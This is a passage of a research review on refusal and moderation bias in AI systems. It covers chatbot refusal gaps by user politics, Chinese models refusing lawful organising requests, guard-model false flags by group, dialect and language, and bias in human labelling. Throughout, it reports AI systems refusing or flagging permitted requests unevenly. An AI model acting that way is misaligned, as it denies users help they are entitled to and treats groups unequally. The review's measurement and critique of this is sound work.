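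Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which included instructions on political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Businesses that build on Claude do not have to use those instructions, so Claude's refusals may differ for their customers.

Anthropic has kept using the test, and in a 2026 update on election safeguards it reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. That finding covers sensitive subjects in general, not only politics.

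OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the Mexican border, the charged liberal question asks why America is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military to make the border safer. These questions are realistic, but they ask for different things, so they are less closely matched than Anthropic's pairs.

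GPT-5 graded the replies for five kinds of bias, including political refusals. OpenAI describes such refusals as rare but gives no rate and does not compare liberal and conservative questions. It also counts only refusals that its own rules for the model do not justify. If one of those rules affected one party more, the test would not count the resulting refusals as bias.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were political, as many as just under 1% of those could show such signs.

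### Independent results

Phan and colleagues reran Anthropic's test on newer models in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, close to Anthropic's figures for their predecessors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 82%. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, compared with the 96% Anthropic reported for Grok 4 six months earlier. Grok may have changed between versions, or different test conditions may explain part of the drop. The score also covers unequal effort, so it doesn't show that Grok refused one side more often.

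OpenAI's models seem to have become less likely to refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5 between July and September 2025. At 1.2%, few users from either party would get a refusal, although most refusals could still go to users from one party.

The clearest evidence of one-sided refusals comes from experiments that keep the question the same and change the user's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer survey questions on subjects such as abortion, Gaza and climate change using a five-point scale. Before each question, they gave the model a short biography stating the user's political leaning, race, gender, age and education.

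| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

*Share of survey questions refused at the first attempt.*

Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused conservatives more often than liberals, but it refused both groups more often than neutral users, so stating either leaning seems to have made it more cautious. Much of its caution concerned abortion, where it refused 72% of the time.

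GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4%, and no detail in the biography changed either model's refusal rate by more than five percentage points. But Gemini often discussed the issue at length without choosing a point on the scale. After repeated attempts, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had no usable rating for 47% of questions from conservatives and 37% from liberals. If these replies count as refusals, Gemini has a gap too.

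*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a larger Claude model. Its scripted users revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the model took no position, even if it explained both sides.

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 refused strongly conservative users 65% of the time and everyone else 97% of the time. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives more often than liberals. The gap between strong conservatives and strong liberals was roughly 12 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and 24 for Mistral. Grok 4.3 showed no gap, and Google's Gemma refused everyone.

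The two Claude results do not necessarily conflict. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues stated the user's leaning, tested many subjects and asked for a rating. Timoneda let users reveal their opinions and asked for the model's own view. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid giving opinions on subjects like abortion, so when it gave a conservative its opinion, it departed from that training and did not necessarily serve that user better. When Timoneda's users asked about Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time regardless of their politics. A gap in refusals between conservatives and liberals, in one model on one subject, is therefore weak evidence about a company's products as a whole.

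### Chinese models and rules that are uneven by design

The discussion so far has been about whether chatbots apply a neutral standard unequally, but in China the standard itself is political. Regulations there require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes safety refusals from censorship, which it defines as refusals that suppress politically sensitive content.

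Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how closely refusals follow such political boundaries. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (two GPT models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

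| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

*Share of English requests refused.*

Kimi supplied a practical plan when the user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion. This was true even of pro-government requests, where they refused 23.6% of those to express an opinion and 53.7% of those to organise. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

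Liu and colleagues also asked the models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four models completed the task, and they correctly classified 95.2% of the critical requests as involving no mobilisation. Yet the Chinese models had refused 42% of anti-government requests of this kind, so confusion between criticism and organising does not fully explain the refusals. Some of them may go further than the law requires, because a developer risks more by allowing forbidden content than by refusing permitted content.

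If a rule forbids helping people organise against the government, refusing those requests enforces the rule correctly, and a more accurate classifier would refuse more of them.

Counting only outright refusals can also understate the effect. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political replies deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between Chinese and foreign settings was much smaller in the Chinese language than in English. Counting deflections too widened the Chinese-language gap, but it remained smaller than the English one.

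Liu and colleagues do not claim to have proved that regulation causes these refusals. Training data and other developer choices could contribute, and the American models also refused more often when the setting was China, perhaps because organising there can endanger the organiser. Other studies have found related patterns. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures at very high rates when asked in Russian. Timoneda cites an earlier finding that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

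### Suppression or unequal violations

For some models and some subjects, the evidence supports critics who believe that chatbots suppress conservative speech. Llama 4 Scout's gap is large, and the unequal replies about Islam and Christianity came from a leading commercial model. But GPT-6 Luna showed little difference between conservative and liberal users, and Opus 4.8 answered strong conservatives more often than any other group.

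A chatbot may also refuse one party's requests more often because that party breaks the rules more often. Suppose 2% of one party's political requests and 6% of the other's contain abuse that the rules forbid, and the chatbot refuses all of those and nothing else. It refuses the second party three times as often without making a mistake. A raw count of refusals for each party therefore cannot establish bias.

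This argument can explain a gap in real conversations, but not the gap in Llama 4 Scout's responses, because conservatives and liberals asked that model identical survey questions. The argument also needs a definition of violation that both sides could accept, which is hard to find when staff must judge whether a political claim is "misleading". Testing with matched pairs of requests avoids some of this difficulty, if both requests in a pair are equally permissible.

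### The US executive order

Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which it describes as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples compares a model's responses to paired requests. The model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races.

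The order applies to government purchases, not to the chatbots that companies offer the public. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Suppliers must provide documents, including their usage policies. A company that loses a contract for breaking the terms may have to pay for removing its model. Neither the order nor the budget office's instructions set a maximum refusal gap, so officials have considerable discretion over what counts as neutral.

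That discretion worries people who see governments as the greater threat. According to Schaul, Democrats feared that the order could tilt AI to the right. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's November test in the context of the administration's growing campaign against "woke AI", and The Decoder wrote that the order probably prompted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts. It cited a line in Claude's training about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

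The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits of this kind since early 2024 and has reported on political bias since February 2025, both before the order. Government pressure may still have influenced how prominently the company published its results, or what it did next. None of the tests described here compares the same model's refusals before and after the order, so the order's effect on refusals is unknown.

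Pressure from one government could also affect users elsewhere. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported in July on a study that found major models likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. On the same day, Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reported that chatbots criticised Western leaders more readily than authoritarian ones. A company could treat American liberals and conservatives equally and still give dissidents less help.

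## Audits of moderation classifiers by group, dialect and language

Researchers test guard models that anyone can download and the few moderation services that companies offer to developers, because outsiders cannot run test cases through the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their own chatbots. They run texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless through a classifier and compare each result with the label. If they know which group a text mentions, or which dialect or language it is in, they can calculate how often the classifier flags harmless texts and misses harmful ones for each group, dialect or language.

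### Why a flag rate is not an error rate

Some audits skip the labels and report only how often a classifier flags texts about each group. Like a raw count of refusals by political party, that figure mixes correct flags with false ones. If *v*, *m* and *f* are again the rates of violations, misses and false flags, then

flag rate = *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted texts, whichever group they mention. If 10% of the texts about group A and 30% of the texts about group B break the rule, it will flag 12.5% of the texts about A and 27.5% of those about B. The flag rate for B is more than twice the rate for A, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups.

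Labels solve this problem only if they are right and the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) state both assumptions in *Lost in Moderation*, their audit of five commercial services, including OpenAI's Moderation API. In 2024 they sent these services about five million queries from four collections of texts, with each collection half hateful and half harmless.

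The results for OpenAI's service depended heavily on which collection of posts it was tested on. On HateXplain, which consists of short posts with mostly explicit hate, the service wrongly flagged 41% of harmless posts and missed 9% of hateful ones. On a collection of posts that imply stereotypes without stating them, it wrongly flagged 9% of harmless posts and missed 53% of hateful ones.

The ranking of groups also depended on the dataset, so audits using different datasets could reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues measured how reliably each service gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments, OpenAI's service scored 72% on texts about LGBTQ people, its worst result for any group, but on HateXplain it scored 95% on them, its best.

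Other failures were harder to blame on the choice of texts. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. All five services missed much of the hate speech without slurs, and they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which someone challenges abuse and often quotes it.

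### Web sentences about gender and nationality

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, took English sentences from Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers use for training, instead of a collection of hate speech. They ran the sentences through three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge. They also applied four simpler filters of the kind developers use to clean training data, including a list of sexual words. They counted a sentence as mentioning a group if it contained a word for that group or named someone whom the Wikidata database lists as a member.

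| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard | Sexual-word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 48.5% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% | 47.3% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 61.4% |
| Non-binary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% | 66.9% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% | 46.4% |
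| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

*Share of sentences flagged, among those that at least one of the four filters had flagged.*

All three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems erase marginalised groups. They write that non-binary people also fared worse than men, but in their own figures, Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than those about men.

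The selection of sentences weakens the conclusion. All 72,659 had already triggered at least one filter, so the rates are weak evidence of how the guard models treat a typical sentence about a transgender person. The reasons for selection also differed by group. The sexual-word list matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, so the sentences about transgender people probably contained more sexual material.

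This difference could account for much of the gap. If Llama Guard flagged only sentences that matched the list, and at the same rate for both groups, it would have to flag about 44% of them to reach 21.5% for cisgender people. It would then flag about 34% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with the 38.1% it actually flagged. In practice, Llama Guard's verdicts agreed only weakly with the list, so the difference in matches probably accounts for less of the gap than in this extreme case. But sentences that match the list can also differ in how explicit they are, and without labels for each group, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap consists of false flags.

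The figures for Central America need even more caution. The sexual-word list matched 99.3% of these sentences, while the list of slurs matched 0.2%. Most of the sentences probably came from pornography or escort advertising, which a guard model with a rule on sexual content might be right to flag. Stranisci and colleagues don't explain the result or report the number of sentences. The 0.2% figure implies at least 400, so the result is not due to a tiny sample, but most of the sentences could still have come from a few websites that repeat the same phrases. The result is poor evidence that guard models are biased against Central Americans.

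Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a model's training data. They would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. The researchers deliberately picked more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so the share of false flags among all guard-model flags could be different. The students disagreed with each other fairly often, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

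The students also did not apply the guard models' rules. All three models flagged an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, and one reason given for keeping it was that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. That reason concerns what a training set should contain, not whether the advertisement complied with a policy on sexual content. Some flags do look mistaken by any standard, such as those on a sentence about how a Black woman's songs about sex were received in the early 1970s. But the paper does not compare the students' decisions across groups, so it does not measure whether the models' error rates differ by group.

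*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) compares errors on texts that people had labelled for bias against particular groups. On its measure of disparity between the targeted groups, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.51 for misses and 0.05 for false flags. The more serious inequality was therefore in how well the model protected different groups from abuse, which a comparison of flag rates could easily hide.

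### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard for classifiers because the same word can be an insult or a friendly greeting, depending on who says it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the racist n-word, the homophobic f-word and the misogynist b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

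Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute AI2). They also tested Perspective API for comparison, an older Google service that scores comments for toxicity and is being retired. Across all three slurs, each system's agreement with the community's judgement, measured by kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30. A program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions.

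Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance. Chance and Chang see this as a heavier burden on Black users, whose reclaimed language the systems handle worst. The pattern is consistent, but the mix of sources differed by slur. DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, supplied 65 of the b-word posts, 44 of the n-word posts and 32 of the f-word posts. With only 100 posts per slur, the size of the differences is also uncertain.

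WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and it does not classify slurs as derogatory or reclaimed, so Chance and Chang counted any flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. They did the same with Llama Guard. This is a reasonable way to compare systems, but a flag on a reclaimed slur may be correct under a system's own policy. Llama Guard's rule on hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a reclaimed slur does not do, so flagging one is an error. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to protected groups, so it is more debatable whether flagging a reclaimed n-word is an error.

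The human judges also had an advantage over the language models, because the researchers who collected the labels asked them to assume that the author belonged to the community in question. The models' basic prompt included no information about the author. Without that information, a careful human moderator might also have flagged some of the posts. A chatbot company lacks the same information when users have not said who they are.

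Chance and Chang then gave the models a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told them to assume that the post's author belonged to the community. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became some of the most characteristic terms in the models' explanations, while observations about the posts themselves, such as their playful or affectionate tone, largely disappeared.

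The decisions changed less. Most of the labels that Gemma 2 changed became correct, while Llama 3 and WildChat generally introduced more errors than they fixed. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect a model's justifications more than its decisions. Because the longer prompt also included the author's identity, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the definitions from that of the identity information.

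ShieldGemma outputs only the probability that a text breaks a written policy, without explanation. For this model, the researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of reclaimed posts it recognised, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement of any system. But the probability fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were closer, at 0.15 and 0.13. The added sentence therefore worked much like raising the threshold for flagging a post, which reduces false flags at the risk of missing more real abuse.

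These results suggest that a sensible explanation for a flag may only repeat the policy, so a user who reads it may wrongly assume that the classifier considered the points it mentions. The results come from older and mostly small models, and a recent large model might use definitions better.

### Trading false flags for misses

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of error on the same texts. It combined seven existing tests of safety classifiers, taking about 200 items from each, half harmful and half harmless. The comparison below omits one of the seven, a test of everyday moral judgement, which guard models are not designed for.

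| System | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma rarely flagged harmless texts but missed half of the harmful ones, while WildGuard missed far fewer but made over three times as many false flags. A gay teenager who wants to write about his life might prefer ShieldGemma, while someone who receives homophobic abuse, possibly the same teenager, might prefer WildGuard. Judging fairness by false flags alone would favour systems that let more harmful text through.

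ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, so its misses include many texts that its developers never meant it to catch. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlapped with one of the tests, which may have improved their results.

The general-purpose models' results varied widely around their average. Across all seven tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts, including a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful texts, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

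The best choice also depends on how common violations are. Hu calculated that if at most 5% of texts are harmful, OLMo makes the fewest total errors of the six general-purpose models, counting missed violations and false flags equally, even though it misses most violations. If only one text in a thousand were harmful, about one in 74 of Llama Guard's flags would be correct at the error rates in the table. Its false-flag rate would probably be much lower in practice, because some of these tests contain harmless texts chosen to look dangerous.

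Small changes to a prompt can also change which error a model makes. Hu had the models answer A to flag a text and B to pass it. Swapping the letters raised OLMo's false-flag rate on the moral-judgement test from 3% to 73% and lowered Llama's on a test of exaggerated caution from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions usually mattered less. Companies that build classifiers by prompting a model should therefore check whether such details change the error rates.

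Hu also tested whether the models' confidence could show which decisions a person should review. Gemma 2's error rate fell from 17.3% on all the texts to 8.4% on the half where it was most confident. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Having people review only the low-confidence decisions will catch few errors if a model is confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* covers only English and does not compare groups or dialects, so it cannot show whether these errors affect some groups more than others.

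### Accuracy across languages

A classifier with a low error rate in English can have a high one in other languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful and harmless sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful sentences below contain no slurs or swearing, while many of the harmless ones resemble hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it.

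| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: false flags | Qwen3Guard 8B: misses | PolyGuard: false flags | PolyGuard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard missed nine times as much of this hate in romanised Hindi as in English. It barely distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones in romanised Hindi, yet its false-flag rate was lowest there, so an audit that counted only false flags would have suggested that it treated Hindi speakers best. To avoid this mistake, *BabelSafe* (2026), a comparison of multilingual guard models, highlights low false-flag rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful texts.

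Larger models did not close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each model ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. In nine of the languages, the average rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so people could judge these sentences well. PolyGuard did no better than the larger Qwen3Guard in either language, although its developers had trained it on both.

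Comparing a classifier's best and worst results across many languages exaggerates the differences between languages. If a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 sentences per language, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. With 400 sentences per language, the average gap would be 4.6 points. The test had about 140 hateful sentences per language, so small differences, such as that between English and Spanish, could be due to chance. Chance cannot explain the gap of nearly 70 points between English and Hindi.

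The false-flag rates are less useful as estimates of what ordinary users experience. Most people do not write sentences that closely resemble hate speech, and developers designed these guard models for requests to a chatbot, not for social media posts. The rates also depend on how researchers treat doubtful verdicts. Qwen3Guard can label a text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag. If they had also counted "controversial", the small version would have flagged between 78% and 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. Stranisci and colleagues counted both, which helps explain Qwen3Guard's high flag rates in their audit.

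Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems. The paper argues for judging messages by what they do instead of the words they contain, but it does not test this argument, and its measurements do not depend on it.

Other work also suggests that English results don't reliably predict results in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around safety policies for African languages, found that every family of guard model scored highest on the English version of the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes such drops to models' lack of practice at separating safe from unsafe text in a language, even one they may reason well in. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that a company that checks its thresholds only in English will make less reliable decisions for speakers of languages with little training data, without any sign that something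 is wrong.

The gap appears to be smaller for the safeguards that developers train into chatbots themselves. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that these safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English, though the difference varied with the type of harm. A chatbot might therefore appropriately refuse a request in Arabic while a separate classifier mislabels the conversation.

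### English dialects and image prompts

The evidence on dialects is less consistent. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmful, in five English dialects.

One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 43.8% in Chicano English and 32.4% in African-American English. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard American English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at about 8%. Unfamiliar spelling probably did not cause the higher rates, because adding random typing errors to the standard prompts made almost no difference.

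OpenAI's Moderation API erred in the other direction, missing more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. It flagged 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African-American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts in each. This is limited evidence that the service treats harmless prompts equally across dialects, because these prompts described everyday photographs and few would have come near any threshold for flagging. In a smaller test, the service also flagged fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German, and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

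Kim and colleagues traced the false flags to a shortage of dialect in the training data. When they trained a filter of the same design only on standard English, its false-flag rates for dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect made up 1% of the training examples, the average difference fell to about 0.1 points. Real speech would probably require more dialect examples, because the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them.

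### From open guard models to commercial chatbots

These error rates may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Their developers use their own classifiers and can also draw on earlier messages and human review, while most of the audits tested isolated sentences. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation might recognise a reclaimed slur, or might make the same mistake as the classifier.

Most of these audits concern hate speech or sexual content, because researchers have large labelled collections of both. A company may also ban people for fraud, hacking or research on dangerous biology, but nobody has published comparable error rates by dialect or nationality for those rules. A classifier that mistakes affectionate banter for abuse might still be equally accurate across groups when people ask about malware.

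OpenAI's Moderation API is the closest outsiders can get to a chatbot company's own classifier. Hartmann and colleagues found that, like many open models, it missed implicit hate and reacted to words for particular groups. Unlike the open image filter, it did not tend to flag harmless prompts in African-American English. A bias in one classifier is a reason to test for it in another, but the second may not have it or may err in the opposite direction.

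Weaker detection outside well-resourced languages is more likely to carry over, because it appears in models from different developers and persists in larger ones. In 2024, OpenAI reported gains outside English for its moderation model, which also suggests that the earlier version was weaker there, since a weaker version would have had more room to improve.

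## Bias in human reviewers and in the labels classifiers learn from

The audits described above count a classifier's verdict as an error when it contradicts a human label, so their results depend on the people who wrote the labels. Human raters also label many of the examples that classifiers learn from, and human reviewers later check some of what the classifiers flag. If raters mistake a friendly greeting for abuse, the classifier may learn to flag it, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake will uphold the flag.

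### Labels for African-American English

The best-known studies of labelling concern social media and predate ChatGPT. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In the smaller collection (about 25,000 tweets), the estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This does not prove that the raters were wrong, because the compilers had found the tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech.

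When the researchers trained a classifier on these labels, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African-American English tweets that raters had marked as inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African-American English (94.3% versus 87.5%), probably because raters had marked most of those tweets as offensive. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed this disparity. If the raters had wrongly marked harmless tweets as offensive, the true rate of wrongful flags for the dialect was probably higher.

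In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern using five sets of labelled tweets. Classifiers trained on these sets tended to predict abuse substantially more often in African-American English than in standard English.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether raters would judge the dialect differently if they knew what it was. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different raters in each.

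| What raters were told | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dialect or race | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

*Raters' answers on whether a tweet in African-American English could offend anyone.*

The drop suggests that some raters had mistaken unfamiliar dialect for abuse. But three-quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. The sample also included tweets that earlier raters had called hateful or abusive. The experiment does not show whether the raters became more accurate or just more lenient towards all tweets in the dialect.

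Raters' beliefs matter as well as their knowledge. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive 15 posts were and to answer questions about their own attitudes. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the five posts hostile to black people less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. No belief or identity the researchers measured was significantly related to how offensive raters found the five posts in African-American English.

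In a second experiment, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives did rate posts in African-American English as more offensive. But some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs, and conservatives in the first experiment were more offended by swearing in general. The evidence that prejudiced raters miss abuse of black people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they wrongly flag black users' dialect.

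Hiring more black raters might not be enough to correct the labels. Black and white raters in the first experiment did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, although only 13% of the raters were black. Not every black American uses or knows the dialect, so a company would do better to check whether raters know it than to assume so from their race.

### How a majority outvotes the people who understand

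Dataset builders often collect several ratings of each text and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 20% of the available raters know that a phrase is a friendly greeting in some dialect, and the other 80% read it as a threat. A company randomly assigns these raters to label 1,000 harmless messages that contain the phrase.

| Raters per message | Messages correctly labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
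| 3 | 104 |
| 5 | 58 |
| 25 | fewer than 1 |

With five raters, the majority is right only if at least three know the phrase, which happens only 5.8% of the time. Adding raters makes these labels worse because voting corrects random slips when most individual judgements are correct, but magnifies a misunderstanding that most raters share.

If the finished dataset contains only the majority's answer, the classifier learns that the phrase is almost always a threat, and nobody who uses the data can see that a fifth of the raters disagreed.

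### Disagreement about chatbots' replies

Researchers have since built datasets that keep individual ratings of chatbot replies. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced chatbot safety ratings from people of different backgrounds. Its larger part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. According to *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data, 173 raters from the United States and India judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, with an average of about 72 responses per question. In one conversation, the user says she is fine, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have to talk to it. Raters had to decide whether this reply was unsafe for any reason.

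With three ratings of a reply, a two-to-one split could easily be chance. Seventy-two ratings give a much better estimate of how divided people are. Even then, if half of the raters were American and half Indian, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 23 percentage points between the two groups, so researchers must pool many conversations before they can say the groups differ.

More recent work has found that disagreement among raters often varies with their backgrounds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites an experiment in which men rated chatbot replies as less toxic than women did. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that the effect of a rater's background depended on the prompt. For example, race, sexual orientation and political affiliation all influenced how much weight raters gave to possible harm to children. A company could not correct for this by uniformly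 raising or lowering one group's scores.

Experts disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) compared three expert raters of chatbot replies about mental health. One rater gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5 for how well they handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, while another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. Each applied their own standards consistently, so the label on a reply to the nurse's question about a fatal dose might depend mainly on which expert the company hired.

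The wording of the question can also change the gap between groups' ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people rate AI-generated images from 0 (safe) to 4 (unsafe). When asked how harmful the images were to themselves, black raters gave an average of 1.20 and white raters 0.77. When asked about harm to other people, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, respectively, a gap less than half as large. White raters evidently knew that some images would bother others more than themselves. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that white raters' scores rose more than other raters' when the question was about other people.

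### Bias or a difference of values

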